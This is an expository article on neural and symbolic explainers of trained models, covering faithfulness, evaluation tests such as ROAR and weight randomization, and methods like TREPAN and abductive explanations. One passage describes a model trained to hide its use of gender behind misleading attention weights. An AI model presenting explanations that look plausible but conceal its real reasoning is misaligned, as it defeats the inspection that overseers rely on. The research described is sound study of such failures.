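# Neural networks that explain trained models: how they work, how faithful they are, and how they compare with symbolic tools

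## What a neural explainer is and what it is asked to do

Research in explainable artificial intelligence tries to show people why a trained model produced a given output. It focuses mainly on neural networks, because a network returns a decision without a reason. A bank may feed an applicant's details into one and get back "refuse", and neither the applicant nor the loan officer can tell why. One remedy is to use a second network to explain the first. The *target model* is the trained model whose decisions need explaining, and a *neural explainer* is a neural network that outputs explanations of it. Engineers train some neural explainers from scratch for a single target model. Others are general-purpose language models prompted to explain the target model, and in some recent work the target model explains itself.

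The explainer is itself a neural network, so it may be as opaque as the target model. It may learn to produce explanations that read well but have little to do with the target model's computation, and a reader cannot detect this from the explanation alone. The main alternative is a *symbolic tool*, which finds explanations by search or proof and expresses them as rules, trees or logical conditions.

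### From printed rules to trained explainers

Explanation was easier when programs ran on rules that people had written. Stanford researchers developed MYCIN in the 1970s to advise physicians on bacterial infections, and it stored its medical knowledge as if-then rules. One rule was, roughly, "if the organism is gram-negative and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it is *Neisseria*." According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective chapter by members of the project, the explanation facility began as a debugging command that displayed the current rule in program code. The team then saw that showing the rule in English would partly justify the program's questions to a physician.

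The finished facility went much further. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. When the physician types WHY, the program displays the rule that needs the answer, with three of its conditions already established and one outstanding. A second WHY displays the goal that the rule serves. Typing HOW about an established fact displays the rule used to conclude it or, if the physician supplied the fact, the words "You said so" and the question number. The program drew these answers from a stored record of every goal, every rule tried, and the clause at which each failed rule had failed.

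In such a system, the explanation was an English translation of the computation. However, the retrospective chapter lists as one of MYCIN's weaknesses that it did not encode why its rules were true, so a student could see exactly which rule had run and still not understand the medicine.

A neural network leaves a trace too, in the sense that an engineer can write down every intermediate number. The numbers just do not correspond to conditions that anyone could check. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, sets out why. Each unit of a network adds up the outputs of the units below it, each multiplied by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function:

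net input of unit *i* = Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *a*ⱼ + *θ*ᵢ

Here *a*ⱼ is the output of unit *j*, *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight on the connection from *j* to *i*, and *θ*ᵢ is the bias. One such sum is easy to follow, but the networks of Craven's time had hundreds or thousands of weights and biases, and today's language models have billions. The effect of one input often depends on the values of the others, so it can't be understood in isolation. A concept that is meaningful to people also usually has no unit of its own. The network encodes it as a pattern across many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns.

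Craven uses "activation" for the output of a single unit. Today the term more often means the whole vector of numbers that a network computes at one layer. In a language model, which processes text in short pieces called tokens, it means the vector at one layer and one token position.

Neural networks were more accurate than rules on many problems. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik) compared networks with decision trees learned directly from the same data, and the networks did better on all four data sets. So researchers in the 1990s kept the networks and tried to extract rules from them after training. *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* (Thrun) presented this as a way to address the networks' low "human comprehensibility". By 1995 there was enough of this work for a review, *Survey and critique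 of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle), which warned that trained networks might never realize their full potential without some capacity for explanation.

Trained explainers followed in the later 2010s, partly to make explanations faster. Many popular methods for explaining a single decision query the target model many times and start again for each new input. *Efficient XAI Techniques* (Chuang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that SHAP, a widely used method for scoring input features, takes around 27 seconds to explain one image of 32 by 32 pixels. An *amortized explainer* is a network that is trained once and then produces each explanation in a single forward pass. On a data set with 13 features, the paper lists about 0.99 seconds per record for SHAP and 0.00015 seconds for an amortized explainer called CoRTX. CoRTX's error was larger, 0.007 against 0.0021,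 as one would expect when a single network has to serve every input.

From about 2023, researchers also began using language models as explainers because these models could write explanations in ordinary sentences. This work often uses two training techniques, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *Fine-tuning* trains an already trained network further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. In *reinforcement learning*, the network produces an output and receives a score rather than a correct answer, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

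### A loan model small enough to check by hand

Real target models are too large for anyone to know the right explanation, so a small example with a known rule is useful. Suppose a bank's model receives three yes/no facts about an applicant: steady income (I), collateral (C) and no prior default (N). It approves the applicant exactly when I holds and at least one of C and N holds, or in symbols I ∧ (C ∨ N). The decision to be explained is for an applicant who has all three.

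| Steady income (I) | Collateral (C) | No prior default (N) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | approve (the applicant) |
| yes | yes | no | approve |
| yes | no | yes | approve |
| yes | no | no | refuse |
| no | yes | yes | refuse |
| no | yes | no | refuse |
| no | no | yes | refuse |
| no | no | no | refuse |

Even here, the single decision is harder to explain than it looks. Removing the applicant's income turns the approval into a refusal. Removing only the collateral or only the clean record changes nothing, because either one is enough alongside the income, but removing both leads to a refusal. Telling the applicant that the loan depended on the collateral would therefore be wrong, and telling her that the collateral was irrelevant would be a little misleading.

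The table also doesn't show how the model arrives at its answers. A "counting" network could use one output unit that adds 2 for income, 1 for collateral and 1 for a clean record, and approves when the total reaches 3. A "pairing" network could have two hidden units, one that switches on when I and C both hold and one that does so when I and N both hold, and approve if either is on. For the applicant, the pairing network's hidden-layer activation is (1, 1). Without her collateral it would be (0, 1). Both networks reproduce all eight rows, but only the pairing network has a unit that represents "income together with collateral".

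### What an explainer receives and what it returns

An explanation may concern one decision or the whole model. A *local* explanation covers a single row of the table and answers a question such as "Why was this applicant approved?" A *global* explanation answers "How does this bank decide?", and the formula I ∧ (C ∨ N) would be a complete one. A reader can learn almost nothing about the next applicant from a local explanation, even a correct one.

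Methods also differ in how much access they have to the target model. With *black-box* access, the explainer has only the model's inputs and outputs, as an outsider usually does when submitting applications and seeing the results. With *white-box* access, it also has the weights and activations. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) sorts more than 110 explanation methods for language-processing models by these and a few other properties, including the intended audience. For example, a diagram of how relevance flows through the layers may suit the model's developer but be useless to a customer.

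An explainer needs white-box access to tell the counting network from the pairing network, but activations can contain information that plays no part in the decision. Lyu and colleagues cite an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy in which language models encoded grammatical features such as tense and number, although the task made them irrelevant to the answer. If the loan model's activations encoded the applicant's postcode but the model did not use it to decide, an explainer that output "postcode" would correctly identify information in the network but give a false reason for the approval.

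The neural explainers themselves are easiest to tell apart by their output:

- Some return scores. The explanation is a *feature attribution*, one number for each of I, C and N that expresses its part in the decision.
- Some return rules, such as "if I and C, then approve". A network may write the rule itself, or a language model may put into words a rule that a symbolic tool has found.
- Some return free sentences. An *activation verbalizer* is a language model that takes another model's activation as its input and describes it in words. Other language models learn to describe their own behavior.

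An explainer with a freer output format can express more, but it is harder to say what would make its output false. A rule about the loan model is right or wrong on each row of the table, whereas a statement such as "The applicant's overall financial profile was strong" is compatible with nearly any model a bank would use.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two ways an explanation can succeed. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation is to people, and *faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects the reasoning that led the model to its prediction. The paper's first example is a neural explainer. Researchers collect human-written explanations, train a text generator to produce similar ones, and attach the generator to a model. Because the training rewards resemblance to human explanations, the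 procedure favors plausibility and does not guarantee faithfulness.

For the applicant with all three features, such a generator trained on loan officers' letters might write, "Approved, because the applicant has never defaulted on a loan." The model would have approved her even with a default on record, and it rejects applicants who have never defaulted but lack a steady income. Most readers would still accept the explanation, and the generator might well give the same one for any model that approved her, whatever that model computed.

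Lyu and colleagues give an extreme example of each property. A printout of all the target model's weights would be perfectly faithful but convince nobody. An explanation that simply repeated which features the readers said they would use themselves would seem entirely reasonable to them but contain no information about the model. MYCIN's printed rules are closer to the printout, since they showed a student what had run but not why it made medical sense.

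An explanation is most dangerous when it has high plausibility but low faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. Even an unfaithful explanation would then have legal consequences. Explanations can also be made misleading on purpose. Attention weights govern how much each word contributes at a given step, and many people read them as a measure of importance. Lyu and colleagues describe work by Pruthi and colleagues, who trained a model to put very little attention weight on words such as "he" and "she" while still using gender in its predictions. A user who inspected the weights would have concluded that the model had no gender bias.

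An implausible explanation does not prove that the explainer is bad. If a feature scorer reports that a model judges film reviews mainly by words like "the" and "a", the scorer may be wrong. But the model may really depend on those words because of some accident in its training data, in which case the odd explanation is valuable. A reader cannot tell which is true by judging whether the explanation seems reasonable. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue against using human judgments of quality to measure faithfulness, since people who could recognize a faithful explanation on sight would already understand the model and not need one.

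Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation short enough to be useful leaves something out, so it will disagree with the model on some inputs, and a critic who looks hard enough can always find one. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or in a particular region of the inputs. This seems right for any model of realistic size. The loan table covers every case in eight rows, but a table for a model with 30 yes/no features would need more than a billion. The drawback of the graded view is that somebody must decide how much faithfulness is enough for a given use, and they leave how to measure that as an open problem.

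Researchers also disagree about what an explanation has to be faithful to. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that many evaluations rest on the unstated assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under that assumption, the counting network and the pairing network must receive the same explanation. Lyu and colleagues reject the assumption, pointing out that different sorting algorithms return identical lists by different steps. Their objection plainly holds for the two loan networks. How much it matters depends on who wants the explanation. An applicant who wants to know what would have changed the decision needs only the table. An engineer who relies on a verbalizer also needs its description to match the network's internal steps. "The model combines income with collateral" correctly describes the pairing network's hidden layer but is false of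 the counting network, which has no hidden layer.

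## How to test an explanation before relying on it

Nobody can look up the right explanation for a trained model, so researchers test explanations indirectly. Most tests use the explanation to predict what the target model will do on another input or after a change to its weights, then check the prediction. Lyu and colleagues advise running more than one test, pointing out that many check only a necessary condition of faithfulness. Failing such a test counts against an explanation, but passing it does not establish that the explanation is right.

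### Fidelity of a surrogate

A *surrogate* is a simpler or more convenient model trained to imitate the target model, such as a decision tree fitted to a network's answers. Its *fidelity* is the share of inputs on which it gives the same output as the target model, measured on inputs that were not used to fit the surrogate. The correct answers do not matter for this measurement, because a good surrogate repeats the target model's mistakes.

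Suppose someone summarizes the loan model as "approve if the applicant has a steady income". This rule agrees with the model on seven of the eight rows, a fidelity of 87.5%, but even "refuse everyone" would score 62.5%. Fidelity also depends on which applicants the tester counts. If only one real applicant in a hundred has a steady income but neither collateral nor a clean record, the income rule's fidelity rises to 99%, though it is still wrong about every applicant the model refused despite a steady income.

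Fidelity concerns outputs alone, so it cannot tell the counting network from the pairing network.

Some explanations do not produce a decision that a tester could compare with the target model's. For these, researchers often train another model, called a simulator, to predict the target model's answer from the explanation. Lyu and colleagues warn that the explanation may give the answer away. For example, if the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, an explanation containing "not" probably accompanies the answer "contradiction". The simulator can learn this cue without learning anything about the target model's reasons.

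### Deleting and inserting features

For feature attributions, the usual test is to remove the features with the highest scores and see how far the target model's output falls. An insertion test runs the other way, starting from a blank input and restoring the highest-scored features first. DeYoung and colleagues defined two widely used measures of this kind for a set *R* of features that an explanation picks out:

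comprehensiveness = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* without *R*)

sufficiency = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* with only *R*)

Here *s*(*x*) is the model's score for the decision it made on input *x*, such as the probability it assigned to that decision. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because removing the chosen features should lower the score sharply. Despite the name, it should have *low* sufficiency, because the chosen features alone should keep the score where it was.

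In the loan example, let the score be 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and let "removing" a feature mean setting it to "no". For the applicant who has all three:

| Set to "no" | Decision | Drop in score |
|---|---|---|
| Income | refuse | 1 |
| Collateral | approve | 0 |
| Clean record | approve | 0 |
| Collateral and clean record | refuse | 1 |

A tester who deletes one feature at a time sees only the first three rows and wrongly concludes that collateral and the clean record are both irrelevant. The last row shows that at least one of them matters. Trying every combination would prevent this mistake with three features, but thirty features have too many combinations to try, so testers have to sample, and the result can depend on which combinations they choose.

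The choice of deletions can change which explanation does better on a measure called infidelity. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes infidelity as the squared difference between the drop that the scores predict and the drop observed, averaged over many deletions. The predicted drop here is the sum of the deleted features' scores, and lower infidelity is better. Suppose one explanation of the approval scores income, collateral and record as (1, 0, 0) and another scores them as (1, ½, ½). If the tester deletes single features, their infidelities are 0 and 1/6, so the first explanation does better. If the tester deletes pairs, they are 1/3 and 1/6, so the second does better.

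Removing an input also creates a problem, because a network needs some value for every input and the tester must put something in the gap. In the loan model, "no" in the third column means that the applicant has defaulted, not that the record is missing. Removing pixels from a photograph leaves gray patches, and removing words can leave a sentence that nobody would write. The target model's training included few or no such inputs and did not determine how it should respond to them. When the score falls, the tester cannot tell from the size of the drop whether the model lost information it relied on or is just reacting to a strange input.

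Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. Their image classifier was right on 76.68% of ordinary test photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average color, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained a new network on photographs damaged in the same way, and it reached 63.53%. The damaged photographs therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, and most of the first network's drop in accuracy came from their unfamiliar appearance.

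A test with this weakness can give a wrong explanation a high score. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately incorrect heat map that can outscore leading methods on existing metrics.

### Removing features and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called RemOve And Retrain, or ROAR:

1. Use the attribution method to score the pixels of every training and test image.
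2. In each image, replace a chosen fraction of the highest-scored pixels with the average color.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat for several fractions, and compare the results with those for pixels chosen at random.

Better scores should produce a larger drop in the new network's accuracy. The first test used artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, ranked in the worst possible order. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly, so the worst ranking looked informative. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features had been removed and the informative ones began to be removed too.

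On real photographs, some popular methods did no better than random selection. These were plain gradients, which measure how much a small change in each pixel would alter the output, and two refinements, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which combine many noisy estimates, did far better. The study required a lot of computation, with 540 altered data sets and five networks trained for each variant.

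ROAR tests a retrained network rather than the one that needed explaining, a weakness its inventors acknowledge. Suppose the bank's records also state whether the applicant owns a home, and applicants own a home exactly when they have collateral. If the target model uses only the collateral entry, an explanation that names collateral is right. But after that entry is removed, the retrained network would get the same information from home ownership, and accuracy would not drop. Hooker and colleagues therefore recommend testing at several levels of removal, since accuracy should fall sharply once all the redundant features are removed.

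Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a less obvious problem. They blurred finished attribution maps without using the image or the model. Blurring cannot add information about the model to a map, yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. The shape of the removed regions seems to explain the improvement. On a set of bird photographs, removing half the pixels at random positions left the retrained network with 71% accuracy, while removing a single random rectangle of the same area left it with 28%, though neither choice of pixels depended on the target model. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two winning methods appeared to remove whole objects while the others removed more scattered pixels, so part of the winners' lead may have come from the shape of the regions they removed.

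### Randomizing the target model's weights

An explanation of a model should change if someone replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomized a network's top layer, then the next layer down as well, and so on until no learned weights remained, comparing the new attribution map with the original at each stage. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorized more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

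Plain gradients and a method called GradCAM passed the test. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works back through the network, gave almost the same maps no matter how much of the network was random. Its maps looked convincing because they outlined the object in the picture, but they resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses no trained model.

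The randomization test also works for explanations in words. The generator described earlier, which learned from loan officers' letters, might well write "the applicant has never defaulted" about a random network too, and so fail the test. Once trained, an amortized explainer does not normally use the target model's weights, so randomizing them cannot change its output. The tester has to train a second explainer on the randomized model and compare the two.

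Adebayo and colleagues found that the result of a randomization test could depend on how similarity was measured. After they randomized several blocks of the network, integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. When they kept the plus and minus signs, the correlation fell to zero almost immediately. The result can also depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed on these pictures.

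Passing the test shows only that the explanation depends on the weights. A scorer that scored the least important features highest would also pass.

### Planting the cause

When the right explanation isn't known, an experimenter can create a test by deciding in advance what the model will rely on. Lyu and colleagues describe how to do this with film reviews. The experimenter first reassigns the labels at random, so that words such as "great" no longer predict anything, then changes every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in the others. Any model that does better than chance on these reviews must be using the articles, so an explainer that points to "great" is wrong. An explainer that has only learned what people expect to hear will usually fail this test, because no one would expect a model to judge a review by its articles.

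*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applies the idea to features inside a language model. The experimenters insert a word that changes the sentiment of a sentence and first check that the model's output moves in the expected direction. If the word makes no difference to the output, the experiment cannot test explanations of that output. They then record which internal features respond to the edit, and treat those as the right answers and others as distractors. They score an attribution method on how well it ranks the right answers above the distractors, where 0.5 is chance.

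Planted causes give the clearest results of any test here, but they are artificial. A single telltale word is much simpler than most of what a model learns by itself, so an explainer that finds it may still miss a combination such as "collateral or a clean record". Experimenters can plant combinations too, but confirming that the model has learned them takes more work.

### Predicting the model on changed inputs

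*Counterfactual simulatability* is how much an explanation helps an observer predict the target model's output on changed inputs. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) developed it as a test for plain-language explanations in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*. In one of their examples, GPT-4 said that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 said that pork belly would not be hard to find. The explanation was reasonable as a statement about Morocco, but it would lead a reader to predict GPT-4's second answer incorrectly.

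To test each explanation, Chen and colleagues had language models write up to ten related questions. Human annotators then decided which answer, if any, the explanation implied for each question. The researchers discarded the questions for which the explanation implied no answer and asked the model the rest. *Precision* is the share of those questions that the model answered as the annotators had inferred. *Generality* is one minus the average similarity between the questions, so an explanation scores higher if it has consequences for many different cases.

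In the loan example, "Approved, because the applicant has never defaulted" implies that the model approves anyone who has never defaulted. Three other applicants in the table have never defaulted, and the model approves only one of them, so the explanation's precision is one third. "Approved, because she has a steady income and collateral" applies to only one other applicant, whom the model also approves, so its precision is perfect but its reach is small.

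On yes/no questions that require several steps of reasoning, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81–84% for GPT-4, both leading models at the time. Guessing would give about 50%. To check the method, the researchers made a model defend the answer it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. Human ratings of the explanations' plausibility had almost no correlation with precision (0.012), which supports Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that human approval cannot measure faithfulness.

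The annotators in this study always saw the explanation, but they could have predicted some answers from general knowledge alone. Two later papers, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), control for this by having the observer predict the model's answer once without the explanation and once with it. Only an improvement counts in the explanation's favor. The result still depends on which changed inputs are tested, and Chen and colleagues suggest that users pick the ones they care about. For a bank, those would be applications near the line between approval and refusal.

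### Do the tests agree with one another?

Metrics for testing explanations often disagree with one another. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a study by Tomsett and colleagues in which several popular metrics correlated only weakly, and the method ranked highest by one metric often came last under another. *DocXEval* (2026) compared metrics across models and data sets for document understanding. One metric had correlations of about 0.5 to 0.65 with others, but two had no correlation with any of the rest. For explanations written in words, *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two pass/fail metrics to the same answers to commonsense questions. The metrics disagreed on 36% to 54% of cases, depending on the model, and the average of 48% was close to the 50% expected from two coin tosses.

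Shanklin and colleagues suggest that metrics can disagree without any of them being broken, because an explanation can be read in more than one way. "Collateral and a clean record" can mean that the approval depended on these features or that they were enough to secure it. For the applicant in the example, the first claim is true, since removing both features leads to refusal, and comprehensiveness gives the pair a perfect 1. The second claim is false, because she would also need an income, and sufficiency gives the pair its worst possible value. On this view, a tester has to decide which claim the explanation will be used to make before choosing a metric.

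Shanklin and colleagues consider the notice that US lenders must send to people they refuse, which has to state the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing those reasons. It compares the applicant with an approved reference applicant, divides the difference in score among factors such as credit history, and names the factors with the largest shares. The law requires the stated reasons to be accurate but doesn't prescribe a single way to select them. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the legal setting justifies some of the procedure's choices and leaves others open.

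That argument explains why two sound metrics may disagree, but it doesn't show that any given metric is sound. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) tested metrics by planting the reasons for a model's answers. They made two edited versions of a language model, mainly by putting false facts into its instructions. One version might be told that Rihanna is a researcher and the other that she is a lawyer. Asked whether she is a singer, both should answer "no", but for different reasons. Zaman and Srivastava then had a metric score both explanations for one version and recorded how often the matching one scored higher. A metric that chose at random would be right half the time.

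None of the seven metrics tested on four tasks with two models was significantly better than chance in every case. The most reliable one rewords the model's written reasoning and checks whether the answer stays the same. It scored above chance (0.50) in all eight measurements, but the difference was statistically significant in only five, and its best score was 0.609. Other metrics varied widely. One that replaces the reasoning with dots scored 0.824 on fact-checking with one model and 0.280 with the other.

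Some of the worst scores are less damning than they look, because Zaman and Srivastava counted ties as misses and pass/fail metrics produce many ties. With the same model, the metric that uses dots scored 0.008 on fact-checking in its pass/fail form and 0.824 in its graded form. Simulatability scored below 0.08 everywhere, but it too had few possible values. This version also used the original question rather than changed ones, so the result is weak evidence about the test by Chen and colleagues. Planting facts in the models did not always work either. On the analogy task, the edited models assigned the supposedly faithful explanation a higher probability less than half the time, so scores from that task deserve little weight.

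Even with these allowances, a published metric may not work on a new model, so it is safer to test the metric on that model first. The tester plants a cause in the model, confirms that the model uses it, and checks whether the metric can tell a true explanation from a false one. The table shows where each test applies.

| Test | Explanations it can judge | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Rules, trees and other surrogates that return a decision | The target model's outputs |
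| Deletion and insertion | Feature scores and selected sets of features | The target model's outputs on altered inputs |
| ROAR | Feature scores, across a whole data set | The training data and many training runs |
| Weight randomization | Any kind, given a way to measure similarity | The target model's weights |
| Planted causes | Any kind that could name the planted cause | The ability to train or edit the model, or to edit its inputs |
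| Counterfactual simulatability | Sentences and rules that imply answers for other inputs | The target model's outputs, and human or model observers |

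## Symbolic tools: extracted rules and proved reasons

Anyone can apply a rule to a new input and compare the result with the target model's output, which makes rules easier to test than most other explanations. Symbolic tools produce rules in two ways. *Extraction*, the older approach, builds a tree or a set of rules that imitates the whole target model, usually with some errors. It often needs only the ability to query the model. *Proof* establishes which feature values were enough to guarantee a single decision. It allows no errors, but so far it works only on fairly small networks.

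### Rules from inside the network and from its answers

The 1995 review by Andrews, Diederich and Tickle sorted extraction methods by how much they use the network's internal structure. *Decompositional* methods derive rules for each hidden and output unit and then combine them. *Pedagogical* methods treat the network as a black box and learn rules from its outputs. *Eclectic* methods mix the two. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) still divides tree extractors into pedagogical and decompositional ones.

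A decompositional method would extract the same final rules from both loan networks, but it would also extract intermediate rules from the pairing network, because only that network has intermediate steps. There it would find one hidden unit that stands for "income and collateral", another for "income and clean record", and an output unit that needs either one. In the counting network, it would find the combinations of inputs that bring the total to 3.

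Larger networks are much harder to describe with simple rules. Craven and Shavlik point out that several early methods assumed every hidden unit behaved like a switch and could write only "and" rules. Suppose a unit turns on when any 10 of its 20 inputs are on. Describing it exactly would take 184,756 "and" rules, one for each choice of ten inputs. Craven and Shavlik had found in earlier work that such methods usually produced rule sets far too complex to understand.

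### How TREPAN grows a tree

Craven and Shavlik's method, TREPAN, is pedagogical. It needs a trained network and its training data, but it never inspects the network's weights.

1. Run every training example through the network and replace the example's label with the network's answer.
2. Start with a tree that has a single leaf.
3. Choose the leaf whose expansion could improve fidelity the most. TREPAN ranks each leaf *n* by reach(*n*) × (1 − fidelity(*n*)), where reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the leaf and fidelity is estimated on those inputs alone.
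4. If too few examples arrive there, make up new ones that satisfy all the tests on the path to the leaf, and ask the network to label them. Craven and Shavlik required at least 1,000 examples for every choice of test.
5. Pick the yes/no test that best separates the network's answers, then try to extend it to an *m-of-n* test, which an input passes if it meets at least *m* of *n* listed conditions.
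6. Query the network again for each new branch. If it almost always gives the same answer there, the branch becomes a final leaf. Otherwise it joins the list of leaves to expand.
7. Stop when the list is empty or the tree reaches a size limit, which was 15 tests in the experiments.

An ordinary tree learner has less data to work with as the tree grows, because every test divides the examples, so its lowest tests may rest on a handful of cases. TREPAN avoids this by using the network to label as many new examples as it needs. The m-of-n tests deal with the other problem, because a condition such as "at least 10 of these 20" takes only one line.

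However, the made-up examples are not always realistic. TREPAN draws each feature separately, according to how common its values are in the training data, so it misses most connections between features. Even if every homeowner in the data has collateral, TREPAN will generate homeowners without it. Some of the tree's tests may then describe how the network treats combinations of features that no real applicant has.

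Suppose all eight kinds of applicant in the loan example are equally common and the tree tests income (I) first. The model refuses everyone without a steady income, so that branch is finished. Half of all applicants reach the other branch, where the label "approve" is right for three kinds out of four, so the branch's rank is ½ × ¼ = ⅛. The tree next tests collateral (C). On this branch, the model approves everyone who has collateral. Among those who lack it, the model approves one kind and refuses the other, so either label is wrong for one kind. A tree that tests I and then C therefore agrees with the model on 7 of the 8 kinds. Adding a test of N raises this to 8 of 8. A single m-of-n test, "at least one of C and N", could replace the last two tests.

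The income test alone already matched the model on seven cases. Adding only the collateral test does not raise fidelity, even though the model uses collateral, so someone who looked only at fidelity might have pruned that test.

Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN's trees with the networks and with trees that a standard learner, C4.5, built directly from the data:

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
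|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters in DNA | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

On all four tasks, the trees copied from networks were more accurate than the trees learned from data, though the difference was not statistically significant for promoters. They were also smaller. On protein-coding DNA, TREPAN's trees averaged 10 tests and C4.5's averaged 155.

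The promoter result is less impressive as an explanation. The tree disagreed with the network on about one test example in seven, and the figures imply that on nearly 6% of the examples the tree was right and the network wrong. Those cases improve the tree's accuracy, but they would mislead someone who wanted to know what the network does.

Even a tree with perfect fidelity does not show how the network reached its answer. The complete loan tree tests income, then collateral, then the record, but neither loan network checks the features one after another. A tree that started with collateral could also match all eight rows, so the order of the tests comes from the tree learner and is not evidence about the network.

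Later researchers kept the basic procedure and changed its parts. According to *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022), some removed unimportant inputs before growing the tree, while others used fuzzy conditions or found new ways to generate examples. Others trained networks to output trees directly. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) introduced TREPAC, which calculates how many examples and tests it needs for a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee. This statistical guarantee limits, with high probability, how often the tree will disagree with the model on inputs like those it sampled. It does not ensure that the tree is right for a particular applicant. The paper applied TREPAC to a study of gender bias in BERT-based language models.

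### Trees that replace a learned policy

Copying is harder when the target model is a *policy*, a model that chooses one action after another, such as a network that plays a video game. Suppose an engineer records the network playing and fits a decision tree to the recording. The tree will eventually make a small mistake that takes the game into a position the network never reached. The recording doesn't show what the network would do there, so the tree is likely to make another mistake.

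*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) describes VIPER, which addresses this by training the tree on positions reached in its own play. In each round, VIPER collects these positions, labels each with the action the network would choose, adds them to the data and fits a new tree. After several rounds, it keeps the tree that plays best. VIPER also gives more weight to positions with a larger difference in expected reward between the network's action and the worst available one, so the tree can differ from the network where the choice hardly matters.

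Bastani and colleagues wanted a policy simple enough to verify, and they proved that their tree never loses at a toy version of Pong. The proof applies to the tree, and it is useful because the tree can replace the network. Once it does, its faithfulness to the network no longer matters. A bank that keeps using its network and uses a tree only to explain it does not get this benefit.

### Proving which features were enough

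An *abductive explanation* is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are. Let *x* be the input, *f* the model and *D* the set of inputs under consideration. A set *S* of features is sufficient if

for every *x*′ in *D*: if *x*′ᵢ = *x*ᵢ for all *i* in *S*, then *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*)

The set is minimal if removing any one feature would break the guarantee. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) computed such explanations for Bayesian network classifiers, a type of probabilistic model, and named them after *prime implicants*, the term in logic for minimal sufficient conditions. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) gave a procedure for any model that can be written as a set of constraints, which includes many neural networks. In a common type of network, each unit outputs the larger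 of zero and its net input, and can be written as a few linear constraints and one yes/no variable.

The procedure passes these constraints to a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying all of them. It starts with every feature fixed at the applicant's value, then drops one at a time and asks the solver for a counterexample, meaning an input that keeps the remaining fixed values but gets a different decision. If the solver finds one, the procedure restores the feature. If the solver proves that none exists, the feature stays out. For the applicant with all three features:

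| Feature dropped | Values still fixed | Solver's result | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | C, N | Counterexample: the model refuses the same applicant without income | Restore I |
| Collateral | I, N | No counterexample | Leave C out |
| Clean record | I | Counterexample: the model refuses an applicant with income only | Restore N |

The result is {I, N}, a steady income and no prior default. If the procedure tries to remove N before C, the collateral, it returns {I, C} instead.

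One pass through the features is enough. The procedure restores a feature only after finding a counterexample. That counterexample still holds when fewer values are fixed later, so the feature would fail the test again.

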